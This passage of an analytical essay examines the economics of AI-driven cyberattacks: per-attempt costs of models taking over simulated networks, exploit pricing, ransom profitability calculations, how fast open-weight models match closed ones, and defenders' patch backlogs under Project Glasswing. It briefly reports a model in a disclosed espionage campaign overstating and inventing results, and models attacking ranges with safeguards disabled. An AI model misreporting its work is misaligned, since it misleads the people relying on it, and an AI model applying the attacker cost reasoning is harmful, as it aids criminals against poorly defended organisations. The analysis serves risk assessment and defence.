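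The cheap models save money on tasks they can solve. AISI compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents, a 45-fold difference.

### The expert's price

As recently as April, one could argue that a human expert was cheaper than the model. In *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley (2026) estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, which had finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, cost about $2,900 to $3,500 per success. An expert who took 14 hours at $125 to $190 an hour would cost $1,750 to $2,625, and Bowley assumed that the expert would succeed the first time.

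That estimate implies a price of roughly $900 to $1,000 per attempt, more than ten times what AISI later reported for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview may well have cost more per token, but the conclusion depends heavily on the price per attempt, and also on the success rate. AISI soon tested a later version that finished six times in ten, which would halve Bowley's estimate and make the model cheaper than the expert.

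By December the comparison was no longer close. At Bowley's rates, $168 buys about an hour of an expert's time. AISI estimates that an expert would need 14 to 20 hours for The Last Ones, and Zero Energy is a harder network, so it is very unlikely that anyone could take it over in an hour. The second premise is therefore true by a wide margin for a simulated network that nobody is watching.

A consultant's hourly rate is only a stand-in for what criminals pay, and skilled criminals in poorer countries may charge much less. But an attacker has to find and trust an accomplice, who may want a share of the proceeds and could go to the police. Using a closed model avoids the need for an accomplice but leaves records with the model's developer.

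### The price of finding something new

Searching for unknown flaws in widely used software can cost far more than a simulated attack, and a whole campaign costs far more than one lucky run. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) examines Anthropic's account of a flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system. The run that found it cost under $50, but Anthropic had made about a thousand runs, for under $20,000 in total, and could not have known beforehand which would succeed. The campaign also produced "several dozen" other findings. If that means 24 to 48, the average cost per finding was at most about $417 to $833.

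Even those are only reported findings, and some may be duplicates or harmless. Pesoli and colleagues therefore treat the search for flaws as a pipeline, with a cost at each stage:

total cost = generating reports + checking them + proving their impact + preparing fixes + reviewing and releasing the fixes.

Their model is for defenders. An attacker can ignore the last two stages but still has to know which reports are real and which flaws are usable. For the attacker the relevant price is

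cost per usable flaw = (generating + checking + proving impact) ÷ (reports × share that are genuine × share of those that are exploitable).

Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports of possible vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, the browser's maker, accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not publish the cost of the search, so Pesoli and colleagues assume that it was between $5,000 and $20,000, and that an expert paid $100 to $250 an hour needs between half an hour and two hours to check each report. The search then costs $227 to $909 per genuine vulnerability, and the checking adds $255 to $2,545. These costs are illustrative, but on these assumptions the human time can cost as much as the model, or more.

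Cheap models may save less than their prices suggest. Pesoli and colleagues point out that a cheaper model with more false alarms can raise the total cost, because someone has to check them all. This objection is weaker for attackers than for defenders, because an attacker can sometimes check a flaw just by trying it on a victim. If it doesn't work, the main downside is that the attempt may alert the victim.

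Turning a flaw into an exploit costs still more. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to exploit the Firefox flaws and got two crude exploits, at about $2,000 each. They worked only in a test environment with some of the browser's security features removed, and Firefox's other defences would have mitigated them. In 2024, a broker called Crowdfense was advertising payments of up to $3 million for zero-days in Google's Chrome browser and $5 million to $7 million for zero-days in the iPhone. Buyers at those prices want exclusive attacks that work reliably against the current product, preferably without detection. The $2,000 exploits didn't meet those requirements, so the price difference doesn't show that AI has made browser attacks a thousand times cheaper.

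Both exploits came from a model that newer ones have surpassed. According to Irregular, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some of them in widely deployed software and mobile systems. Its successful runs also cost substantially less, at the same price per token. It still failed most of the medium and hard challenges on real products, and neither model solved any of the hardest, so there is no cost per success for those yet.

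### From a test to a real target

AISI's $168 paid for running a model with its cyber safeguards disabled, from a foothold inside a network with no security team. A real attacker also has to get access to such a model, choose a victim and obtain the foothold, all of which can take money or time not included in the $168. Security staff who notice the attack will also lower the success rate, which raises the price per success even if the price per attempt stays the same.

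A model can evidently be much less reliable than a person and still cost less, though. Suppose an expert could reliably break into a real company for $2,500, which is 20 hours at the bottom of Bowley's range. At $168 per attempt, a model would be cheaper if it succeeded more than about once in 15 attempts. The true break-even rate is higher, because this estimate leaves out every cost except the model's.

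Human time is the hardest missing cost to estimate. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, its model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the model also overstated its findings and invented results, so the operators had to check its work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Newer models may need less checking, but the published prices don't include any that remains.

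Comparing the price of a model with the price of the expertise it replaces also overlooks the many attackers who never needed that expertise. In Verizon's 2025 review of data breaches, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20% of cases, by abusing stolen login details in 22% and by phishing in 16%. The security company Mandiant found a larger share for exploitation, 33%, in the cases it investigated. Pesoli and colleagues argue that attackers choose the cheapest reliable path to their objective. If a stolen password will do, the relevant comparison is with the price of the password, and cheaper expert hacking may change little. It changes more when passwords are hard to steal, or when an intruder needs skill to get any further after logging in.

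### A profitable crime

A criminal who wants money needs more than a break-in. The attack pays only if

chance of getting in × chance of being paid × payment > cost of the attempt + human time + expected cost of being caught.

Suppose that each attempt costs $168, one in twenty gets in, and one victim in four pays. The criminal needs 80 attempts per payment on average, which cost $13,440. A $5,000 ransom would lose money. A $50,000 ransom would leave over $36,000 to cover the criminal's time, the cost of laundering the payment and the risk of prison. The odds here are invented, but they show why a cheap success in a test doesn't guarantee a profitable business.

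The same calculation also shows that cheaper models help attackers most when they can extract only a little from a victim. When the payment is large, the cost of the model hardly matters, because a gang expecting millions could already afford experts.

### Targets that were never worth the trouble

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reason to think the low prices matter despite the missing costs. It argues that a shortage of skilled people has protected most organisations. Developing an exploit has a large fixed cost, so attackers have concentrated on valuable targets and widely used software, or sent the same automated attack to thousands of victims at once. It has not been worth paying someone to study an obscure booking system used by forty dental practices.

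An agent can study a potential victim for a few dollars. Zhuo and colleagues assume a criminal who wants the most profit across many victims and doesn't care which ones are breached. Failed attempts and results the agent makes up then matter little, as long as attempts are cheap and a few succeed. After a break-in, an agent could also read the victim's files to find what is most valuable and tailor the attack to it. Criminals have relied on ransomware partly because it works much the same way on everyone, and tailoring an attack to each victim used to cost too much. If agents can do the tailoring, they could raise the income from each victim as well as lower the cost of reaching them.

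The economic argument holds, and AISI's prices support part of it. Weak models cost cents per task, and they are most likely to be good enough against neglected systems. At the odds in the ransom example, attempts at $1.19 each would cost $95 per ransom paid, so a ransom of a few hundred dollars would cover them. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise concluded in August 2026 that AI was scaling up attacks on existing gaps, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, but was not yet creating access where basic security was sound. Zero Energy has since weakened the claim about well-secured systems, at least for an attacker who already has a foothold, but attacks on existing gaps are still the problem for most small organisations.

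But Zhuo and colleagues understate the cost of probing thousands more targets when they describe it as almost nothing. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, a thousand attempts would cost $168,000, so their claim holds only where much cheaper models succeed. Finding a victim's most valuable files is also only part of the work that follows a break-in. With the same odds, the criminal needs four break-ins to collect one ransom of a few hundred dollars. If negotiating and arranging payment takes five hours per victim, that ransom requires 20 hours of work. Unless agents can do this work too, the criminal's time will limit the number of victims long before the cost of the model does. More victims also mean more complaints to the police and more payments to trace.

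An attacker who wants disruption doesn't have to negotiate a ransom or launder money. The attack can stop once the system is down, so a successful break-in accounts for most of the total cost. The harm to the victim is also unrelated to what a criminal could earn from it. A small clinic or a rural water company may be able to pay very little, even though many people depend on it.

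## How fast the capability reaches models anyone can download

A closed model with its cyber safeguards switched off carried out the $168 takeovers of Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. Ordinary customers can't switch those safeguards off, but according to the third premise they won't need to, because models of similar ability will soon be available without enforceable safeguards. Most of the evidence concerns the open-weight lag, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well.

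### What a developer gives up

Dividing models into closed and open is a simplification. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a spectrum from systems a company keeps to itself, through paid services, to releases that include the model, its training data and its code. For misuse, the important boundary is where anyone can download the model's weights (its parameters). The developer can then no longer update a filter, cancel an account, shut the service down or see who has a copy. Users can also remove the safeguards built into the model.

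Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Mythos models. Such an order can work because every user must use Anthropic's service to reach the models. Nobody could enforce the same order on an open-weight model that people had already copied around the world.

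When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in August, it acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company held the weights back for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their models most capable of exploiting flaws.

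Even after release, the size of the best open models limits who can run them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, far more than a home computer has. Many people therefore use open models through hosting companies, which can refuse customers. But the developer still has no control over the released model, a refused customer can try another host, and a state or a wealthy gang can buy its own machines.

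Open release also has benefits. AISI notes that users can host a model privately without sending data back to the developer, adapt it to particular tasks, and pay only for the computing. An organisation that builds on an open model also knows that nobody can alter or discontinue it. Open weights support collaboration between researchers and some kinds of safety research that require access to a model's internals, including some of AISI's own. The benefits and the risk have the same source, since nobody can take a downloaded model away from either a hospital or a criminal.

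### AISI's estimate of the lag

AISI published its first estimate in July 2026. It found the closed model that an open model roughly equals and counted the months between their release dates. For short tasks, AISI used 70 of the 96 in its collection so that it could compare models tested at different times. Eighteen require a technical background but little knowledge of security, eight require an expert's knowledge, and the other 44 fall in between. Each model had five attempts at each task.

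GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

Both models did worse on long attacks. In The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for cyber work. AISI's other ranges gave broadly similar results.

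These comparisons gave a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for the open models that AISI tested internally from January to September 2025. The newer figure is for GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time. It understates the lag of other open models, since DeepSeek V4-Pro must have been more than seven months behind on long attacks. But the best open model is the right one to measure when assessing misuse, because an attacker can choose it.

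AISI gives the ranges less weight than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. That is statistically reasonable, but a long attack is closer to what a criminal wants from a model, so the seven-month figure may be more relevant. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its set-up to get their best performance.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, which supports the shorter figure. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's overall ability on the same level as that of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in general ability and four in hacking, so a lag measured on general benchmarks is a poor substitute for one measured on cyber tasks.

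### Kimi K3, close behind and far behind

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it together and published the results on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading US models and step 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts.

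The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Models try to turn each flaw into an exploit and get credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The gap was widest at the most severe level, where the attacker can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 reached that level on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models reached it on 20.

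Anyone who wants to call Kimi K3 far behind can stop there. A model that never produces the most severe kind of exploit differs in kind from one that does so half the time. (Strictly, none in 41 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%.)

But the dates of these results suggest that open-weight models lag by only a few months. No model had completed The Last Ones in public testing until Claude Mythos Preview did in April. Just over three months later, an open-weight developer had a model that could do it, if only occasionally. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is also slightly better than the 16 that AISI recorded for Opus 4.6, the leading model in February, so by that measure it was five months behind.

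Both descriptions are correct because one measures distance in ability and the other distance in time. In the five months between Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3, the best average on The Last Ones rose from 16 steps to 28.5. When the leaders move that quickly, a follower can be only a few months behind and still be much weaker. For time horizons, the length of task a model can complete reliably, the relation is

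ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, a four-month lag means the leading model can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as the open model can. With a seven-month lag, the ratio is 2.8. If the doubling time fell to three months and the lags stayed the same, the ratios would rise to 2.5 and 5. The gap in ability can therefore grow even if the lag holds steady or shrinks a little.

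The two distances matter to different people. The distance in time matters to someone planning how long defenders have to use the best closed models before criminals get something similar. A small company with a neglected network has little use for either distance. It needs to know whether an open model is good enough to break in, and a better model elsewhere helps it only if somebody uses that model to defend it.

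The results are preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what the institutes could run. The institutes tested the US models with their safeguards disabled, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For an attacker, the difference between Kimi K3 and the public version of a US model would therefore be smaller than the scores imply, and Kimi K3 might be more useful for some requests.

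### Whether the lag survived the jumps of 2026

AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the jumps Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring. Later models have largely settled that question.

GLM-5.3 came first. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that Z.ai attributes all its gains to further training. So a developer can make a substantial advance within about two months without building a new model from scratch.

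Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote that GLM-5.3, like their own company's restricted model, Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits by itself. They added that Z.ai released it without meaningful safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but others have also found GLM-5.3 considerably capable. In tests by the company Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it still trailed the leading models. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, got GLM-5.3 to produce working attacks on recent versions of the Firefox browser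 using about $1,000 of computing.

The research organisation Epoch AI rates GLM-5.3 lower. Its index combines many cyber benchmarks, and Barry uses it in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* to place the model level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may well have matched Mythos Preview at some kinds of exploit-building while remaining behind it overall.

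Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest test so far. Moonshot released it in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares it with Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new ranges that have stronger security than The Last Ones. On the first, a small company network called Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. Kimi K3.1 Pro also succeeded once on a harder version, which Mythos 5 came close to completing. Neither solved the third range, Zero Energy. Ten attempts each are too few to show which model is better, and either could have a noticeably higher true success rate. But the results clearly show that an open model had reached the level that models jumped to in the spring, at a cost of about $42 per success.

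AISI concluded that the gap "has broadly held". It treats Mythos 5 as representative of the closed frontier in June, although Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's most capable model.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
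| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General ability | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Index of cyber benchmarks | The frontier of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Three newer ranges | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | 4 months, or 5 to the release of its weights |

Moonshot's model reached this level even though the company tried to limit its cyber capability. Before the open release, Moonshot removed security-related material from two stages of training but kept the general programming tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On Moonshot's own test of exploit-building, the released version solved 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. The removal doubled the failure rate, but the model still solved most of the tasks.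 This supports AISI's view that a developer cannot easily separate the ability to attack from skill at programming.

Moonshot also says that, as a release principle, it does not want open weights to advance the absolute frontier of cyber ability, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Every lag in the table is longer than three months, so a developer could follow the same rule and release considerably sooner than open-weight developers have so far.

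### What a lag in months leaves out

The lag depends on the start and end dates used. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, it is four months if measured to the model's release and five if measured to when people could download it. The download date is better for assessing misuse, because Moonshot could still ban users before then. The starting date is harder to choose. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders in April, so most attackers couldn't use it even with its safeguards on. An open model of similar ability would give them their first access to that level of capability.

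The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that each benchmark suits a particular era, so a single set of them will misjudge the gap over a long period. Once the best models approach full marks, a follower can appear to catch up because the leaders have no room left to improve. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that many early comparisons of two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, used benchmarks with little room left for higher scores, which hid a large difference in the models' ability to build exploits. AISI's newer ranges are valuable partly because models still fail them.

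Even a perfect measurement would not show how much harm a release causes. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has argued that GLM-5.3 reached Mythos Preview's level and that little visibly changed in the month after its weights came out. Lambert concluded from this that an open release of Mythos Preview in April would have accelerated cyberattacks without causing a step change in risk. A wave of critical flaws followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the claim but admits to being nervous about it. A month is a short time in which to look for consequences, and the argument does not challenge the third premise, because it is about what people do with the capability once they have it.

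### The forecast for 2027

Martin reports that the NCSC judges open-weight models "likely" to match the best of today's closed models during 2027. The forecast concerns the abilities that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra displayed on Zero Energy. It is based on open models trailing closed ones by four to six months, according to KBY Technologies.

The dates comfortably support this forecast. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put an open equivalent between March and June 2027. A lag of ten months, the longest AISI found in 2025, would put it in September. The forecast would be wrong only if the lag grew to more than a year. In British intelligence assessments, "likely" means a chance of roughly 55 to 75%, which looks cautious if the recent pattern continues.

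Kimi K3.1 Pro's failure on Zero Energy is weak evidence of how long open models will take to succeed, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed too. More importantly, the lag depends on companies choosing to publish. Z.ai delayed its weights and Moonshot trimmed its model. Either company might decide that a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra is too dangerous to release, or their government might block the release. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. American rules could restrict who hosts or uses such models in the United States, but they could not prevent a Chinese company from publishing one.

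An open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would be a serious matter, even allowing for the limits of the Zero Energy test. The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise the networks of some British organisations, particularly those that fall short of the government's basic security standards. It adds that such attacks would probably be detectable and that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

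The third premise is therefore better supported than it was when AISI made its July estimate. Downloadable models could take over a small, unwatched company network within months of a closed model first doing so. They cannot yet take over a better-secured network, and whether they will be able to in 2027 depends more on what a few companies decide to publish than on what those companies can build.

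### Other ways the ability spreads

Developers can train one model on the output of another, a technique called distillation. It can pass abilities from a closed model to an open one, or from a very large model to one small enough to run on cheaper machines. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation (training on another model's answers) could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks and poorly on cyber ones. If those answers mostly concerned general knowledge and programming, Kimi K3 would have learned less about hacking. This explanation is speculative and relies on an allegation that the model was distilled. If it is right, a closed model's refusals limit what imitators can learn from it as well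 as what users can get from it, but not for long, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was much stronger at building exploits three months later.

Access to closed models can also spread if skilled criminals sell it to novices, as the NCSC predicted in 2025. A buyer needs neither the skill to defeat a safeguard nor the hardware to run an open model. But the seller depends on accounts that the developer can find and close, so the supply can stop without warning.

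Thieves could also steal a closed model's weights. Developers guard against this, and Zhang lists protecting the weights among the standard measures for managing risk. A successful theft would eliminate the lag for whoever held the copy, and the developer could not recall it, just as Z.ai cannot recall GLM-5.3.

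## Whether a head start lets defenders keep up

Open-weight models have recently matched closed ones within four to seven months. If defenders get the best closed model first, they can use those months to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good model. Anthropic built its release of Claude Mythos Preview around this plan. The fifth premise, that defenders cannot close the gaps in time, is in effect a prediction that the plan will fail.

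### What a head start requires

For a single flaw, the plan works if

time to find + time to report + time to fix + time to install < time until attackers have an equal model.

A strong model greatly shortens the search for flaws. It helps less with the later stages: confirming that a flaw is real, telling the software's maintainers, writing and testing a fix, and getting users to install it. It is also uncertain how much time defenders will have, because a competitor may release an equal model early, someone may steal the withheld one, or an attacker with a weaker model may find the same flaw by chance.

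When a model finds thousands of flaws, the number that defenders can fix at once matters as much as how quickly they fix each one. A team that needs only two weeks to fix a flaw can still fall years behind if it can work on just a few at a time. But many flaws are of little use to an attacker, so a head start could work despite a large backlog if defenders fixed the dangerous ones first.

### Project Glasswing

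Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without releasing it to the public. It gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain essential software, including Amazon Web Services, Apple and Cisco. Anthropic's page on the programme, *Project Glasswing*, describes the aim as giving defenders "a head start". Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepted the reasoning on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*. Others suspected the motive was marketing.

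Anthropic said in a 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it was withholding the model because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent such models from being misused. It added that if someone released a similar model without such safeguards, almost anyone could soon exploit flawed software far more cheaply.

Within weeks the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic concluded that software security was now limited by how fast people could verify, report and patch flaws, rather than how fast they could find them.

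In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. The first downloadable models reached that level a little sooner, with GLM-5.3 matching it at building exploits in August and Kimi K3.1 Pro at carrying out whole attacks in November. Glasswing's partners therefore had a head start of roughly four months for building exploits and seven months for whole attacks.

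Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, but only about 200 organisations had this one by the summer. The programme's reach is wider than that number suggests, because many partners make software that millions of others use. Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its scheme for vetted security professionals and created three tiers of access.

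### The repair backlog

Outsiders cannot see most of what the partners fix in their own products, but Anthropic publishes a dashboard with running totals of what it reports to the maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Many of these maintainers are volunteers. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the totals in May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) last updated the dashboard on 2 November.

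| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The last row follows from simple arithmetic:

new backlog = old backlog + flaws reported − flaws fixed.

In the 164 days between the two dates, Anthropic reported 3,491 more flaws and maintainers patched 532. That is about 149 reports and 23 patches a week, so the backlog grew by about 126 a week. If Anthropic had stopped reporting on 2 November, maintainers working at the same pace would have needed nearly four years to clear the backlog. A model that is better at finding flaws makes the backlog grow faster unless maintainers also patch faster.

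*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Anthropic had reported another 4,866 flaws to maintainers. These figures imply that maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them, whereas Anthropic's total of 629 fixes implies 12%.

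Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two counts. The 217 are flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is therefore the better measure of repair, though it is still low.

The backlog also contains reports of flaws that don't exist. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports straight to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 of them by early November. According to Poireault, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed but minor. If half of the unchecked reports were false in both May and November, the backlog of real flaws would still have tripled, from about 930 to about 2,850. Maintainers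 also have to spend time ruling out the false reports.

More flaws have yet to reach a maintainer. Anthropic acknowledged in October, in *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check what its models found. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 reports through that route. Some of the rest had already been reported by someone else, and Anthropic says a lack of capacity held up many others.

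The delay also gives other people time to find the same flaws. In September, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity warned in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) that the longer a finding waited, the more likely someone else was to find and fix it first. Between then and November, the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. If many of these are rediscoveries, that is partly good news, because the flaws have been fixed. But it also means that other people are finding the same flaws independently, and some of them could be attackers.

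VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. This is a reasonable point against the more alarming accounts. It is weaker evidence about the backlog of unpatched flaws, because most of them are still secret and attackers have had downloadable models of similar ability only since the summer or autumn.

Vulnerabilities are repaired much faster when the people who own the code fix it. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security product patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, while volunteers have to coordinate with whoever reported a flaw. Confirming flaws before reporting them also helps. Cornelißen's small AI-assisted search did this for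 all 120 of its findings, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Many Glasswing partners also use Mythos Preview to write patches, so AI can speed up some of the repair as well as the search.

In May, Anthropic estimated that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but an average of this kind can only include flaws that someone has patched. At the time, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

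Installing a patch adds a further delay. Exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, the ratings company Moody's found, according to an October report in the magazine that carried Poireault's article. Models can now turn a public fix into a working exploit for about $1,000, so publishing a fix may end the head start for defenders who are slow to install it.

### Record patching and the November outages

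Large software makers now release far more fixes. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). This is good evidence that a rich company can keep fixing the vulnerabilities AI finds. But its customers then have far more changes to install on systems they cannot easily switch off.

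An unusual number of systems also failed that month. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, lists a nationwide halt to US flights, days without core Microsoft services, and outages affecting Apple, several banks, United Airlines and the National Security Agency's classified network. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*, reported that homeland security and intelligence leaders told a House committee that routine maintenance and patching, not attacks, caused the disruption. Starks (2026), in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, found that federal officials and lawmakers were coming to agree that a rush to patch was the likely cause.

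The link is plausible, but officials stated it less firmly than some headlines did. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said there was "zero evidence" that the failures were related, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Rush to Secure Systems May Be Causing Failures* (2026). He and Senator Mark Warner accepted only that hurried patching may have contributed. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, was 98% certain that no cyberattack was involved, but he blamed new technology running on very old computer systems, which is a somewhat different explanation. If the patching theory is right, AI contributed indirectly, by finding flaws that people then hurried to fix.

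Even very reliable patches can cause frequent trouble when there are this many of them. Suppose each patch has a 1 in 2,000 chance of bringing down an important system. An organisation that installs 60 a month has about a 3% chance of at least one such failure that month. If it installs 1,200, the chance is about 45%. The 1 in 2,000 figure is invented, and real patches arrive in bundles that people can test together, but installing more patches still raises the risk.

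An organisation therefore has to weigh two risks when it decides whether to test a patch before installing it. Waiting makes sense only if

chance of an attack during testing × damage from the attack < chance that an untested patch fails × damage from the outage.

Cheaper attacks raise the left side and favour faster patching. A surge in emergency patches probably raises the right side, because people test each one less. Former security officials have similarly warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can itself increase downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*).

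### Who gains more from AI

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, described this problem two months before the outages. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his argument that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Automated tools work well with clear feedback, such as the signal an attacker's agent gets when an exploit works, but a defender's agent often has no comparable sign of success.

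Mistakes can also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker may lose little from a failed attack, but a defender works on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off staff or stop the business. Someone has to approve changes to those systems and answer for them. Chismon observed that when an attack or a botched defence takes down a company's systems, its board may see little difference between the two, except that it can reprimand the defender.

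Chismon's colleague Paul Chichester is more optimistic. In the June talk that Witts reported, he stressed that frontier models let defenders find vulnerabilities before adversaries do, and told security teams that attackers are not "omnipotent".

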